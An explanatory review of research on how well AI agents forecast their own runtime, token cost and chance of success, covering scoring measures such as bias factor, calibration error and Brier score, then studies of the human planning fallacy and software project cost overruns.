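# Can AI agents forecast how long their own tasks will take?

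## What an agent is asked to predict and how predictions are scored

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Before an agent starts a task, a user can ask it to predict how long the work will take, how much computation it will use, and whether it will succeed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested such forecasts by recording them and then letting the agents do the work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that most forecasts of running time were too high. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts of computation were too low, and *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that agents greatly overestimated their chance of success.

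A programmer might ask a coding agent how many minutes a bug fix will take, to decide whether to wait or start on something else. Other agents can also use these predictions. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) describes manager agents that divide a job among other agents and must choose between a fast method and a slower specialist, and decide which branches to run in parallel and when to stop exploring. If the agents they manage also manage others, timing errors compound from level to level.

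For the person paying for an agent, knowing in advance which task will be expensive matters more than knowing the average cost. Bai and colleagues note that users of coding agents learn the cost only when a task is finished, and pay even if it fails. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reported that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of Maxio, wasted $1,000 in a weekend. Most bills are far smaller. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its coding agent costs businesses an average of around $13 per developer per active day, and below $30 for 90% of users.

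### The agent, its harness and its tokens

A language model by itself only produces text. To work as an agent, it runs inside a harness, which is software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, that gives the model tools, carries out the commands it writes, and feeds the results back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the work as a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, which repeats until the task is done. A question about a program may need only the first step, while a bug fix goes through the whole loop repeatedly. Nobody sets the number of rounds beforehand, so predicting it is a large part of forecasting how long a task will take.

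A forecast therefore concerns a model and a harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats any test of "an agent" as a test of both. The harness can considerably affect how long tasks take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 from Claude Code to Codex, the model took a median of 1.7 times as long on the same tasks with the same instructions, though the provider also changed.

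Models read and write text in units called tokens. For Claude, one token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Vendors bill by the token, and an agent's bill grows in a way chatbot users may not expect. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes an agent fixing one failing test over five requests to the model. The model's first four responses are instructions to read the test, read the code under test, make an edit, and run the test. The fifth is a summary. Each request includes the entire conversation so far, because the model retains nothing between requests. If the first request holds 20,000 tokens, the five send at least 100,000 in total, even if the fix changes only one line.

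The cost of those tokens depends on their type. Output tokens cost roughly five times as much as input tokens. Input the server has stored from an earlier request costs a tenth of the normal input price, but storing it the first time costs up to twice the normal price. In the example, the repeated 20,000 tokens would cost about as much as 28,000 to 48,000 ordinary input tokens, rather than 100,000. A forecast can therefore get the total number of tokens right and the cost wrong, or the reverse, so a test has to state which tokens it counts.

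### Three quantities and three moments

Forecasting clock time, tokens and success requires different kinds of knowledge. Clock time depends partly on things outside the task. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which take 4 seconds to produce on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a vendor's service with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer's graphics card. The prompt doesn't include these details or how many other users the same machine is serving. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use natural runtime as the forecast target, which they measure as the clock time an agent takes when nobody sets it a duration or a limit. They ask for the forecast in one session and run the task in another, with a timer the agent can't access.

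The number of tokens an agent uses doesn't depend on the chip's speed, but it does depend on the route the agent takes. One run may go straight to the right file while another searches a dozen first, and both can end with the same fix. Bai and colleagues ran each of eight models four times on 500 software problems and found that the most expensive run of a problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Even an excellent forecaster therefore could not accurately predict every run.

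Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so the natural forecast is a probability. Whether the agent succeeded also needs an external check. In an example from Anthropic's guide to evaluation, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the agent has not seen.

Each question can be asked before, during or after the work, and the answers inform different decisions. An answer beforehand helps someone decide whether to start. An answer partway through could help them decide whether to stop a run that is likely to fail, so Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of an agent's steps. An answer afterwards can determine whether a person needs to review the result. In one example from their study, a patch failed even though the estimated chance that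 it would work had risen from 72% before any code existed to 78% partway through and 92% once the patch was complete.

In that study, a separate agent built on the same model as the agent that did the work estimated whether "an agent like this one" would succeed. This is close to self-prediction but not identical to it.

Asking an agent after a run instead of before it changes a question about time more than a question about success. Once the run ends, its duration is fixed, and the agent may find it by reading timestamps in its session record. Whether the patch works remains unknown until someone runs the tests, so a probability of success given after the run is still a forecast.

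### The agent's time and the human's time

Many published figures about agents and time measure something other than how well agents predict their own task times. For example, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports a "time horizon" for each model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the times of their successful attempts as a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The model may take much less than two hours, since METR estimates that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not publish exact agent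 times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup.

Some researchers also ask models to predict how long a task would take a human. *BRIDGE* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a description of a task and some reference points for difficulty, then asked how many minutes an expert would need to complete it. A model could predict this well without being able to predict how long its own run would take.

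The time a person would need for a task is also only a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will use, though it can still serve as a starting point for an estimate. Bai and colleagues compared experts' ratings of how long a developer would need for each of their 500 problems with the tokens that agents used. The Kendall rank correlation was weak, at 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. A forecast of "two hours" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it means human time or agent time.

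### Scoring forecasts of time and tokens

Suppose an agent forecasts f₁, f₂ and so on for n tasks, and the actual values turn out to be t₁, t₂ and so on. Subtracting one from the other gives errors that are hard to compare, since ten minutes too many is a gross error for a three-minute fix and a trivial one for a job that runs all day. Ratios avoid this problem. The first measure, the bias factor, is the geometric mean of forecast divided by actual value:

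bias factor = (f₁/t₁ × f₂/t₂ × … × fₙ/tₙ)^(1/n)

A ratio of predicted to actual time above 1 means overestimation, and a ratio below 1 means underestimation. Using the geometric mean to average these ratios matters because the ordinary average is skewed towards overestimation. If one forecast is three times too high and another is three times too low, their ratios are 3 and 1/3. The ordinary average is 1.67, while the geometric mean is 1, which correctly shows no tendency either way.

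It also shows no error, and both forecasts were badly off. The typical miss therefore counts errors in both directions. For each task, take whichever of f/t and t/f is larger, call it m, and again take the geometric mean:

typical miss = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n)

A typical miss of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 2 means they are wrong by a factor of two on average. The typical miss is always at least as large as the bias, whether forecasts tend to be too long or too short, and the two are the same size only when all the errors are in the same direction.

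Neither measure shows whether longer tasks get longer forecasts. For this one fits a straight line to the logarithms of the forecasts and the actual times:

log f = a + b × log t + error

Here b is the slope. If it is 0, the forecasts do not change with the length of the task, and if it is 1, they grow in proportion to it. At 0.5, a task that takes four times as long gets a forecast only twice as long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use all three measures, but call the typical miss "deviation" and the slope the "compression exponent". Neither ratios nor logarithms work when a forecast is zero, and Fable 5.1 returned two zeros among its 216 numerical forecasts in their test.

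A single score is not enough to judge an agent's forecasts, as two hypothetical agents illustrate. Both face five tasks that take 3, 6, 10, 20 and 60 minutes. Agent A forecasts 15 minutes for every task, while Agent B forecasts three times each task's true duration.

| Actual minutes | Agent A's forecast | A's forecast ÷ actual | Agent B's forecast | B's forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
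| 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 18 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 30 | 3 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 60 | 3 |
| 60 | 15 | 0.25 | 180 | 3 |
| **Bias factor** | | 1.29 | | 3 |
| **Typical miss** | | 2.51 | | 3 |
| **Slope** | | 0 | | 1 |

Agent A does better than Agent B on the first two measures, but its forecasts contain no information about any particular task, because it predicts 15 minutes for all of them. Agent B's forecasts are always three times too long, so someone who has learned this from past runs can correct them perfectly by dividing by three. Rescaling helps Agent A very little. Lowering its forecast to 10 minutes, the best constant for these five tasks, only reduces its typical miss from 2.51 to 2.32.

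Before any correction, the more useful agent depends on what the forecasts are for. A manager agent that has to start the longest job first can use B's forecasts, but A's don't help it identify that job. A person who wants the total time for the whole batch would do better with A. The batch actually took 99 minutes, and A's forecasts add up to 75 minutes, while B's add up to 297.

An agent that forecasts about the same duration for most tasks can look well informed on average error if its runs happen to last about that long. In a preliminary study on ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and its documentation, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked two agents for an estimate at the start of each run. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus 4.8's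 runs lasted 85 minutes on average, and 64% of its forecasts fell within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5's runs lasted 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts came that close. But on Opus 4.8's runs of under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's were for the same tasks.

Forecasts can have a slope of 1 and still be wrong. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that forecasts that are always double the actual value have a slope of 1. Forecasts that scatter widely around the line, too high on one task and too low on the next, can have a slope of 1 too. No single adjustment can correct the scatter, and only the typical miss shows it. Several studies also report a correlation, which measures how closely forecasts and actual values move together. It ignores any constant factor between them, so Agent B would have a perfect correlation of 1.

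### Scoring forecasts of success

A single probability forecast is rarely right or wrong. If an agent gives a task a 70% chance of success and then fails, it hasn't clearly made a mistake. Forecasts therefore have to be judged in groups, by their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the tasks given a 70% forecast should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to the tasks that succeed than to the tasks that fail.

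The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Researchers measure calibration by sorting forecasts into groups of similar probability. For each group, they calculate the absolute difference between the average forecast and the share of tasks that succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. A perfect score is 0, and the score depends somewhat on how researchers group the forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues calculate overconfidence, a cruder measure, as the average forecast minus the overall success rate.

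The Brier score responds to both qualities. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, square the difference between forecast and outcome, and average over all tasks:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The score's main virtue is that forecasters can't expect to improve it by exaggerating their confidence. If the predicted outcome really has a 50% chance of happening, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 when it happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, or 0.41 on average.

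Suppose agents C and D each attempt the same ten tasks and complete five. Agent C gives every task a 50% chance of success. Agent D gives five tasks a 90% chance and completes four of them, and gives the other five a 60% chance and completes only one.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C: 50% for every task | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
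| Agent D: 90% or 60% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.245 |
| Agent D, corrected to 80% or 20% | 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |

D's forecasts are 10 points too high in one group and 40 points too high in the other, so its calibration error is the average, 25 points. Its AUROC is based on the 25 possible pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in 16 pairs, the forecasts tie in 8, and the failure has the higher forecast in 1. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 20 out of 25, or 0.80.

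C is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user choose among the tasks, because it gives the base rate, the overall share of successes, as its forecast for all ten. Anyone with a record of past results could do the same without looking at the tasks. D is badly overconfident, but a user who starts with the tasks it rates at 90% will get four of the five successes.

C and D get nearly the same Brier score because D's penalty for poor calibration almost cancels its credit for telling tasks apart. For grouped forecasts like these, the calculation starts with the score for always forecasting the base rate, here 0.25. It adds the calibration penalty, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the success rate in each group (0 for C and 0.085 for D). It then subtracts the credit, which is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate (0 for C and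 0.09 for D). Relabeling D's forecasts as 80% and 20%, to match what happened, would remove the penalty and keep the credit.

Rescaling can correct poor calibration but cannot create discrimination, which is the same contrast as between agents A and B. In a real case, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review patches that the same model had written for 100 software tasks. On average, it estimated a 73% chance that a patch worked, but only 35% did. The researchers then applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The order of the forecasts did not change, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.70), and the ranking may have been no better than chance. The corrected forecasts reflected the overall success rate but were of little help in deciding which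 patch to trust.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

For minutes and tokens, an agent can also express uncertainty with a prediction interval, which is a range with a probability attached, such as an 80% chance that the fix will take between 5 and 40 minutes. Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the stated intervals, and for 80% intervals it should be close to 80%. If an agent gave the interval above for each of the five tasks in the earlier example, the interval would contain three of the actual times (6, 10 and 20 minutes), for a coverage of 60%. This suggests that the range is too narrow, though five tasks are far too few to be sure.

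A range from one second to one year will contain the duration of nearly every task but is useless, so the score also has to account for the width of the range. One way to do this is to score each end of the range as a quantile. Runs that never finish need separate rules. An agent can also reach the right coverage from base rates, by giving the middle 80% of past task durations as its range every time, as long as the new tasks are similar to the old ones. A better agent is right equally often but fits the range to the task, giving 2 to 5 minutes for a small repair and 40 to 90 minutes for a large one, which is more useful to a programmer with one bug to fix.

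## Laboratory experiments on people predicting their own completion times

Much of the research on how well people forecast their own work starts from *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky wrote for the US Department of Defense and published as a journal article in 1979. They noted that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after years of missing their own schedules. They called this the planning fallacy. A person who commits it knows that similar jobs ran late and still believes that the current one will go to plan.

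Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the information people use. Someone planning to build a house can think about the details of that project, such as the foundations, the roof and the order of the work, or ask how long similar houses usually take. Psychologists now call these the inside view and the outside view. The inside view tends to produce forecasts that are too short, because a plan describes the case in which nothing goes wrong. If a building project faces ten independent hazards, such as a strike, a late delivery or a storm, and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners leave out all ten because each seems too unlikely to plan for. Adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, since people start from the planned figure and stay close to it.

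The remedy they proposed begins with a reference class, meaning a group of similar past cases with known outcomes. The forecaster finds the average for that class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. The last step moves the estimate towards the average:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

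Here r measures how well intuitive estimates predict actual times, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If similar theses took 50 days on average, a student predicts 20, and r is 0.4, the corrected forecast is 38 days. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

### Thesis students and a one-hour tutorial

The best-known experiments on the planning fallacy came 17 years later, in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). The first study asked 37 psychology students who had nearly finished an honours thesis when they would submit it. Their best guess averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 on average, and only 30% met their predicted date. When asked how long they would take if everything went as poorly as possible, they gave an average of 48.6 days, which was still a week too short, and fewer than half finished by then. These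 averages exclude four students who had not finished two semesters later, so they understate the delays. Students who predicted longer times still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

Buehler and colleagues tested whether students were trying to look good with their optimistic forecasts, or were stating hopes rather than beliefs. They asked 104 undergraduates to name a school project and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. Some students knew that the researchers would compare their forecasts with the outcome, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. By the students' own reports, school projects took 10.7 days against a forecast of 5.8, and the other tasks took 9.2 days against 5.0. On average, the students were 74% sure that they would finish the school project by the time they had given, but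 37% did. Their high confidence suggests that they believed their forecasts and weren't merely stating hopes.

In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Of these thoughts, 71% were about plans for doing the work, 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience, nearly all of it with projects that had gone well. When the researchers asked the students to explain an earlier project that had run late, they gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than those they gave for a friend's lateness. A temporary cause, such as a broken printer, gives a student little reason to expect the next essay to be late.

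This fits the idea of an inside view but doesn't show that the inside view caused the errors. Students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past than those who finished late. But thoughts about the past were so rare that the study could hardly have detected a link.

In the fourth study, an experiment, 123 students had either one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. A control group only predicted when that would be. A second group, before predicting, recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish the tutorial if they followed that pattern, and wrote a plausible story, based on their past, in which they finished on that date.

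Finally, 123 other students predicted when members of the control group would finish. These observers knew each person's deadline and own forecast. Some also saw the person's plans, some saw how close to deadlines the person had usually finished, and some saw both.

| Who made the forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
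| Thesis students, best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 22.6 | 30% |
| Thesis students, worst case | 48.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 49% |
| Tutorial students, control group | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Tutorial students who recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Tutorial students who also linked it to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers who saw plans and past habits | 8.7 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 71% |

Recalling the past did almost nothing to reduce students' optimism. They said they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then predicted that this time they would finish much earlier. Linking that history to the tutorial removed the bias. Observers overestimated how long the students would take. Even observers who saw only the students' plans predicted 8.0 days, so using the past can't fully explain why outsiders are more cautious. Observers were also much more likely than students to mention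 things that might go wrong.

None of this made the forecasts more accurate, as the column of average misses shows. In the linked group, enough students had become too pessimistic to balance those who were still too optimistic. Longer forecasts help someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a promised date, but they are much less help to someone who has to schedule the next job.

The students would also have been wrong if they had based their predictions directly on their memories. They said they usually finished a day or so before the deadline, which would have meant about nine days on average across the two deadlines, but they took about seven.

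### Plans, wishes and faulty memories

Buehler and colleagues explained the bias mainly by people's focus on plans. Their best evidence is the tutorial experiment, but they acknowledge a gap in it. The students who linked their past experience to the task also had to imagine finishing late, and no group imagined a late finish without drawing on the past. Imagining a late finish may therefore have been enough to change the students' predictions.

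A rival explanation is wishful thinking. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that for a moderate bias this pleasure outweighs the later harm from poor planning. If so, paying people for accurate forecasts should reduce the bias, and paying them to finish quickly should increase it. Earlier experiments found both effects. Wishful thinking would also explain why observers, who gain nothing from a stranger's early finish, aren't optimistic about it. But it fits less well with Kahneman and Tversky's observation that people often underestimate completion times even when they are penalized for it.

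Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead in 2005 that people do consult the past, but remember tasks as shorter than they were. This is plausible because few people time their work, and their estimates of how long a finished task took tend to be too short.

Experiments with origami support this account. Twenty-three students who had never made a particular paper rabbit looked at the instructions and predicted how long they would need to fold three. They overestimated, with a median forecast of 20 minutes and a median time of 11. Another 22 students folded the rabbits first and then estimated from memory how long it had taken. They underestimated, saying 10 minutes when it had taken 13.5. In a larger experiment with 544 students, forecasts moved from overestimation towards underestimation as people folded more rabbits, and their memories of how long the work had taken shifted in the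 same direction. Practice still reduced the average error, from 2.9 minutes after one rabbit to 1.4 minutes after nine.

If faulty memory were the only cause of underestimation, people should not underestimate new tasks. But the thesis students underestimated by three weeks on a project that was new to them in its size and lack of firm deadlines. A faulty memory of folding paper can explain an error of a few minutes in a quiet room, but illness, other courses and weekends also delay a thesis. The two accounts can both be right about different tasks.

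Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, warn that forecasts can be too optimistic even when the forecaster isn't an optimist, because of how the actual durations are distributed. If a job takes 10 minutes on eight days out of ten and an hour on the other two, a person who predicts the most likely duration, 10 minutes, is right 80% of the time. But the average is 20 minutes, so their forecasts add up to half the real total. This can't explain away the 1994 results, however, because a forecaster who knowingly gives the most likely duration should not be 74% sure of meeting a date that only 37% of people meet.

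### When people overestimate

*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), a review of research from several fields, found that studies in engineering and management reported underestimation more often than overestimation, but studies in psychology did not. People may therefore expect to finish too soon less consistently than the 1994 results might suggest.

The length of the task seems to matter. In 1868 the physiologist Karl von Vierordt described what is now known as Vierordt's law: people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Their judgements bunch towards the middle, which psychologists call central tendency. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) looked for the same pattern in tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate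 the duration of long ones, both when remembering and when predicting.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen doubt that this pattern is entirely psychological, because random error can produce it too. Suppose a walk to work takes 8 minutes when the traffic lights are green and 16 when they are red, with equal chances. A walker who can't know the lights in advance can reasonably forecast 12 minutes every day. But if someone sorts the days by walking time, the walker will appear to have overestimated every short walk and underestimated every long one.

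The slope defined earlier has the same weakness, since it also compares forecasts with actual durations. If an agent's runs of the same task vary widely in length, its slope will be below 1 even if its forecast for each task is as good as possible. Grouping tasks by something known beforehand, such as the number of pages to proofread, avoids the problem. Averaging several runs of each task reduces it, but this only works with agents, because people remember the task the second time.

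The wording of the question also affects people's estimates. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported experiments which suggest that people judge small amounts of work or time as disproportionately large. A person could therefore overestimate the time for a small job when asked "How long will this take?" and overestimate their output over a short period when asked "How much can you do by noon?" In one of the experiments, on software projects, people expected a developer to be more productive per hour over 20 hours than over 100, but they did not show the corresponding effect when the researchers varied the amount of work instead of the time.

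### Attempts to improve the forecasts

If people misremember how long tasks took, telling them the real durations should improve their predictions. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) tested this in three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, and accuracy improved in all three. In the first two, college students learned how long they had taken on a similar task before predicting how long they would take to count paper (in one experiment) or write an essay (in the other). In the third, people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long a task had taken others on average before predicting their own time.

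This result is better than the tutorial experiment's, probably because the information was better. The tutorial students relied on rough memories of assignments that differed from their current one, while Roy and colleagues supplied measured times for closely matched tasks. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure requires the same kind of information, so the experiments support the outside view, provided someone has kept records.

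Much more of the research has tried to change how people think about the task. One method is unpacking, which means listing the parts of a task before predicting how long the whole will take. Kruger and Evans tested it in 2004 and, according to Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, found that people who unpack a task give longer forecasts, which reduces the planning fallacy. This may be partly because listing the steps reminds people of ones they would otherwise forget.

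Later evidence on unpacking is mixed. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned online workers to a survey that had them unpack a to-do list or to one that didn't, and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that unpacking raised time estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance events rather than gaps in the forecaster's knowledge. But Carney had not yet compared the estimates with actual completion times, so the result doesn't show whether the longer estimates were more accurate.

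In two experiments with office tasks, forecasts built up from a task's parts were higher than forecasts of the whole task, but they were more accurate in only one of the experiments. In that experiment, forecasts of the whole task were 13% and 26% too low on average in two groups, while forecasts from parts were 0% and 8% too low. Unpacking a task raises the forecast, which makes it more accurate if it was too low and less accurate if it was already high enough.

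Newby-Clark and colleagues found in 2000 that people largely disregard pessimistic scenarios when they predict, even after producing them. Merely listing obstacles did not change their estimates. In later experiments, researchers asked people for a detailed story in which an obstacle makes the task take much longer, and this raised forecasts enough to remove most of the bias. That supports the suspicion that the result in the tutorial experiment came from the gloomier story rather than the past. These experiments don't show that such stories help people tell a slow task from a quick one.

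Implementation intentions are commitments to do something at a particular time and place, such as writing a report at the kitchen table on Tuesday evening. In an experiment that Koole and van 't Spijker published in 2000, students who made such a commitment completed a short writing task more often, and the gap between their predicted and actual completion times narrowed. The commitment helps largely by getting people to finish closer to when they predicted, rather than by making their predictions more realistic.

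Some of these findings have little evidence behind them. In their book, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen caution that some of the advice on time prediction is based on only a few studies, and sometimes on just one. Of the remedies here, using measured durations has the clearest support, because it improved accuracy as well as reducing average bias, and did so for several different tasks.

### Predicting the time saved with AI

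People now also have to predict how long a task will take with help from an AI system. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied these predictions in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, using 1,237 American adults and 24 small tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, summarising an article and explaining how to boil an egg. Of these adults, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take. The other 836 did the tasks, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window, while a hidden timer ran. The researchers counted only adequate answers.

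The predictors expected to save an average of 68.5 seconds per task with AI, but only 17 seconds with help from a highly intelligent person. In fact, working with AI took about as long overall as working alone. It saved 26 seconds on the harder versions of the tasks and nothing on the easy ones. Predictors expected AI to save time on 18 of the 24 tasks, but Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant saving on three. In the worst case, a logic problem, predictors expected AI to save more than two minutes, but people using it took almost two minutes longer, partly because GPT-4o's explanations were hard to follow.

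People underestimated how long tasks would take with AI by 58 seconds on average, while their forecasts for working alone were off by an average of only 2.5 seconds. The second average makes those forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When working alone, people underestimated the time for processing and summarising information by 29 seconds and overestimated the time for writing and editing by 24 seconds.

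The model took only about three seconds to answer. People spent the rest of the time writing prompts, reading replies and finishing their answers, so a faster model would have saved them almost no time. They failed to foresee how long their own part of the work would take.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. People who had AI help did rate the work as less demanding, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. But this explanation is still a guess, because the people who did the tasks and rated their effort were largely not the people who made the forecasts. Experience with AI does not seem to correct the error, since frequent users overestimated its help about as much as others did.

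### Days on the calendar and minutes of work

In an experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students had either one or two weeks to complete a tutorial that took about an hour. Students with one week predicted they would finish after 3.9 days on average, and finished after 4.3. Students with two weeks predicted 7.9 days and finished after 9.1. Both groups had the same work, so the second group spent the extra days on other things. A student could have known that the tutorial would take an hour and still have been wrong about which day they would finish it.

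Deadlines had a similar influence on the school projects that students chose themselves. The deadline had a correlation of 0.82 with the day they finished, but only 0.23 with the day they forecast. They expected to finish a week early and then worked up to the deadline. They misjudged when they would get round to the work, so it's hard to call this a failure to estimate the work itself.

The distinction between completion time (when a task will be finished) and performance time (the time spent working on it) applies throughout the field, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that many studies fail to keep the two apart. *Backward planning* notes that people finish a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks later than they predict, which is an error in forecasting completion time. Someone could correctly predict that getting ready for a date will take an hour and still be late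 because they didn't start early enough.

An agent starts a task when it receives it and does not put it off, so its runtime is closer to performance time. The well-known finding about thesis students is therefore a poor comparison. Folding paper rabbits is a better one, because people did it in one sitting without interruption. They both overestimated and underestimated how long it would take, so an agent that overestimates its runtime does not necessarily differ from people.

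Even the rabbit-folding task is a limited comparison for agents, because it took a few minutes and followed printed instructions, whereas an agent fixing a bug has to find out what the steps are. People can also treat their forecast as a target. The students who predicted their folding time worked slightly faster than those who did not. The difference could be chance, but it is a reason to collect the forecast in a separate session from the work, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did with their agents. Few students will do a week of skilled work for course credit, so evidence on longer jobs has to come from people paid to do them.

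## Software project records and experiments with professional estimators

Software companies estimate work as part of their business, usually in work-hours or money, and many record what the work took. These records cover jobs lasting months or years, far longer than the tasks in the psychologists' experiments. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) brought together ten surveys from six Western countries. Between 60% and 80% of projects ran over their budget or schedule, and the average overrun was 30 to 40%. Larger projects tended to do worse. In a Dutch survey, 28% of all projects overran by 10% or more, while 55% of those that took more than 200 person-months overran by more than 10%.

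None of the ten surveys drew a random sample, and the known response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Most relied on managers to report on their own projects. The figures are therefore rough, but much more reliable than the most famous number in the field.

That number comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy whose 1994 CHAOS report put the average cost overrun at 189%. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken report that they could not find a definition of the measure. The group wrote in one place that projects overran their estimates by 189%, and in another that they cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from the group's own distribution of overruns and got close to 89%. The group refused to explain how it had chosen the projects, but one of its later publications mentions that it had asked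 executives to share "failure stories". The average overrun it reported fell to 69% by 1998 and 43% by 2002, and it is hard to believe that the industry improved that fast. In a report on one project, an overrun of 146% was excused because it was better than the industry average.

Even the more careful figure of 30 to 40% mixes medians with means, which can differ widely. One of the ten surveys covered 72 American projects and found a median cost overrun of 34%. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, list the same survey's mean as 67% and its largest overrun as 526%. The mean is higher than the median because a few projects had very large overruns.

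### The heavy tail

The clothing company Levi Strauss budgeted less than $5 million for a new computer system in 2003, and in 2008 it took a $192.5 million charge for the botched project. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) looked for similar cases among 1,471 IT projects, most of them run by public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%. Those projects contribute 33 points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

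The 2022 study had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what its owners had budgeted, while the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,870 projects (40%) went over budget and 495 (11%) cost more than double their budget. The share over budget is well below the surveys' 60 to 80%, perhaps because this study used companies' and agencies' records instead of questionnaires. The records may also understate overruns, because only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached shared data and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

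Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the large overruns follow a power law. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is roughly

share = (x/2)^(−1.3)

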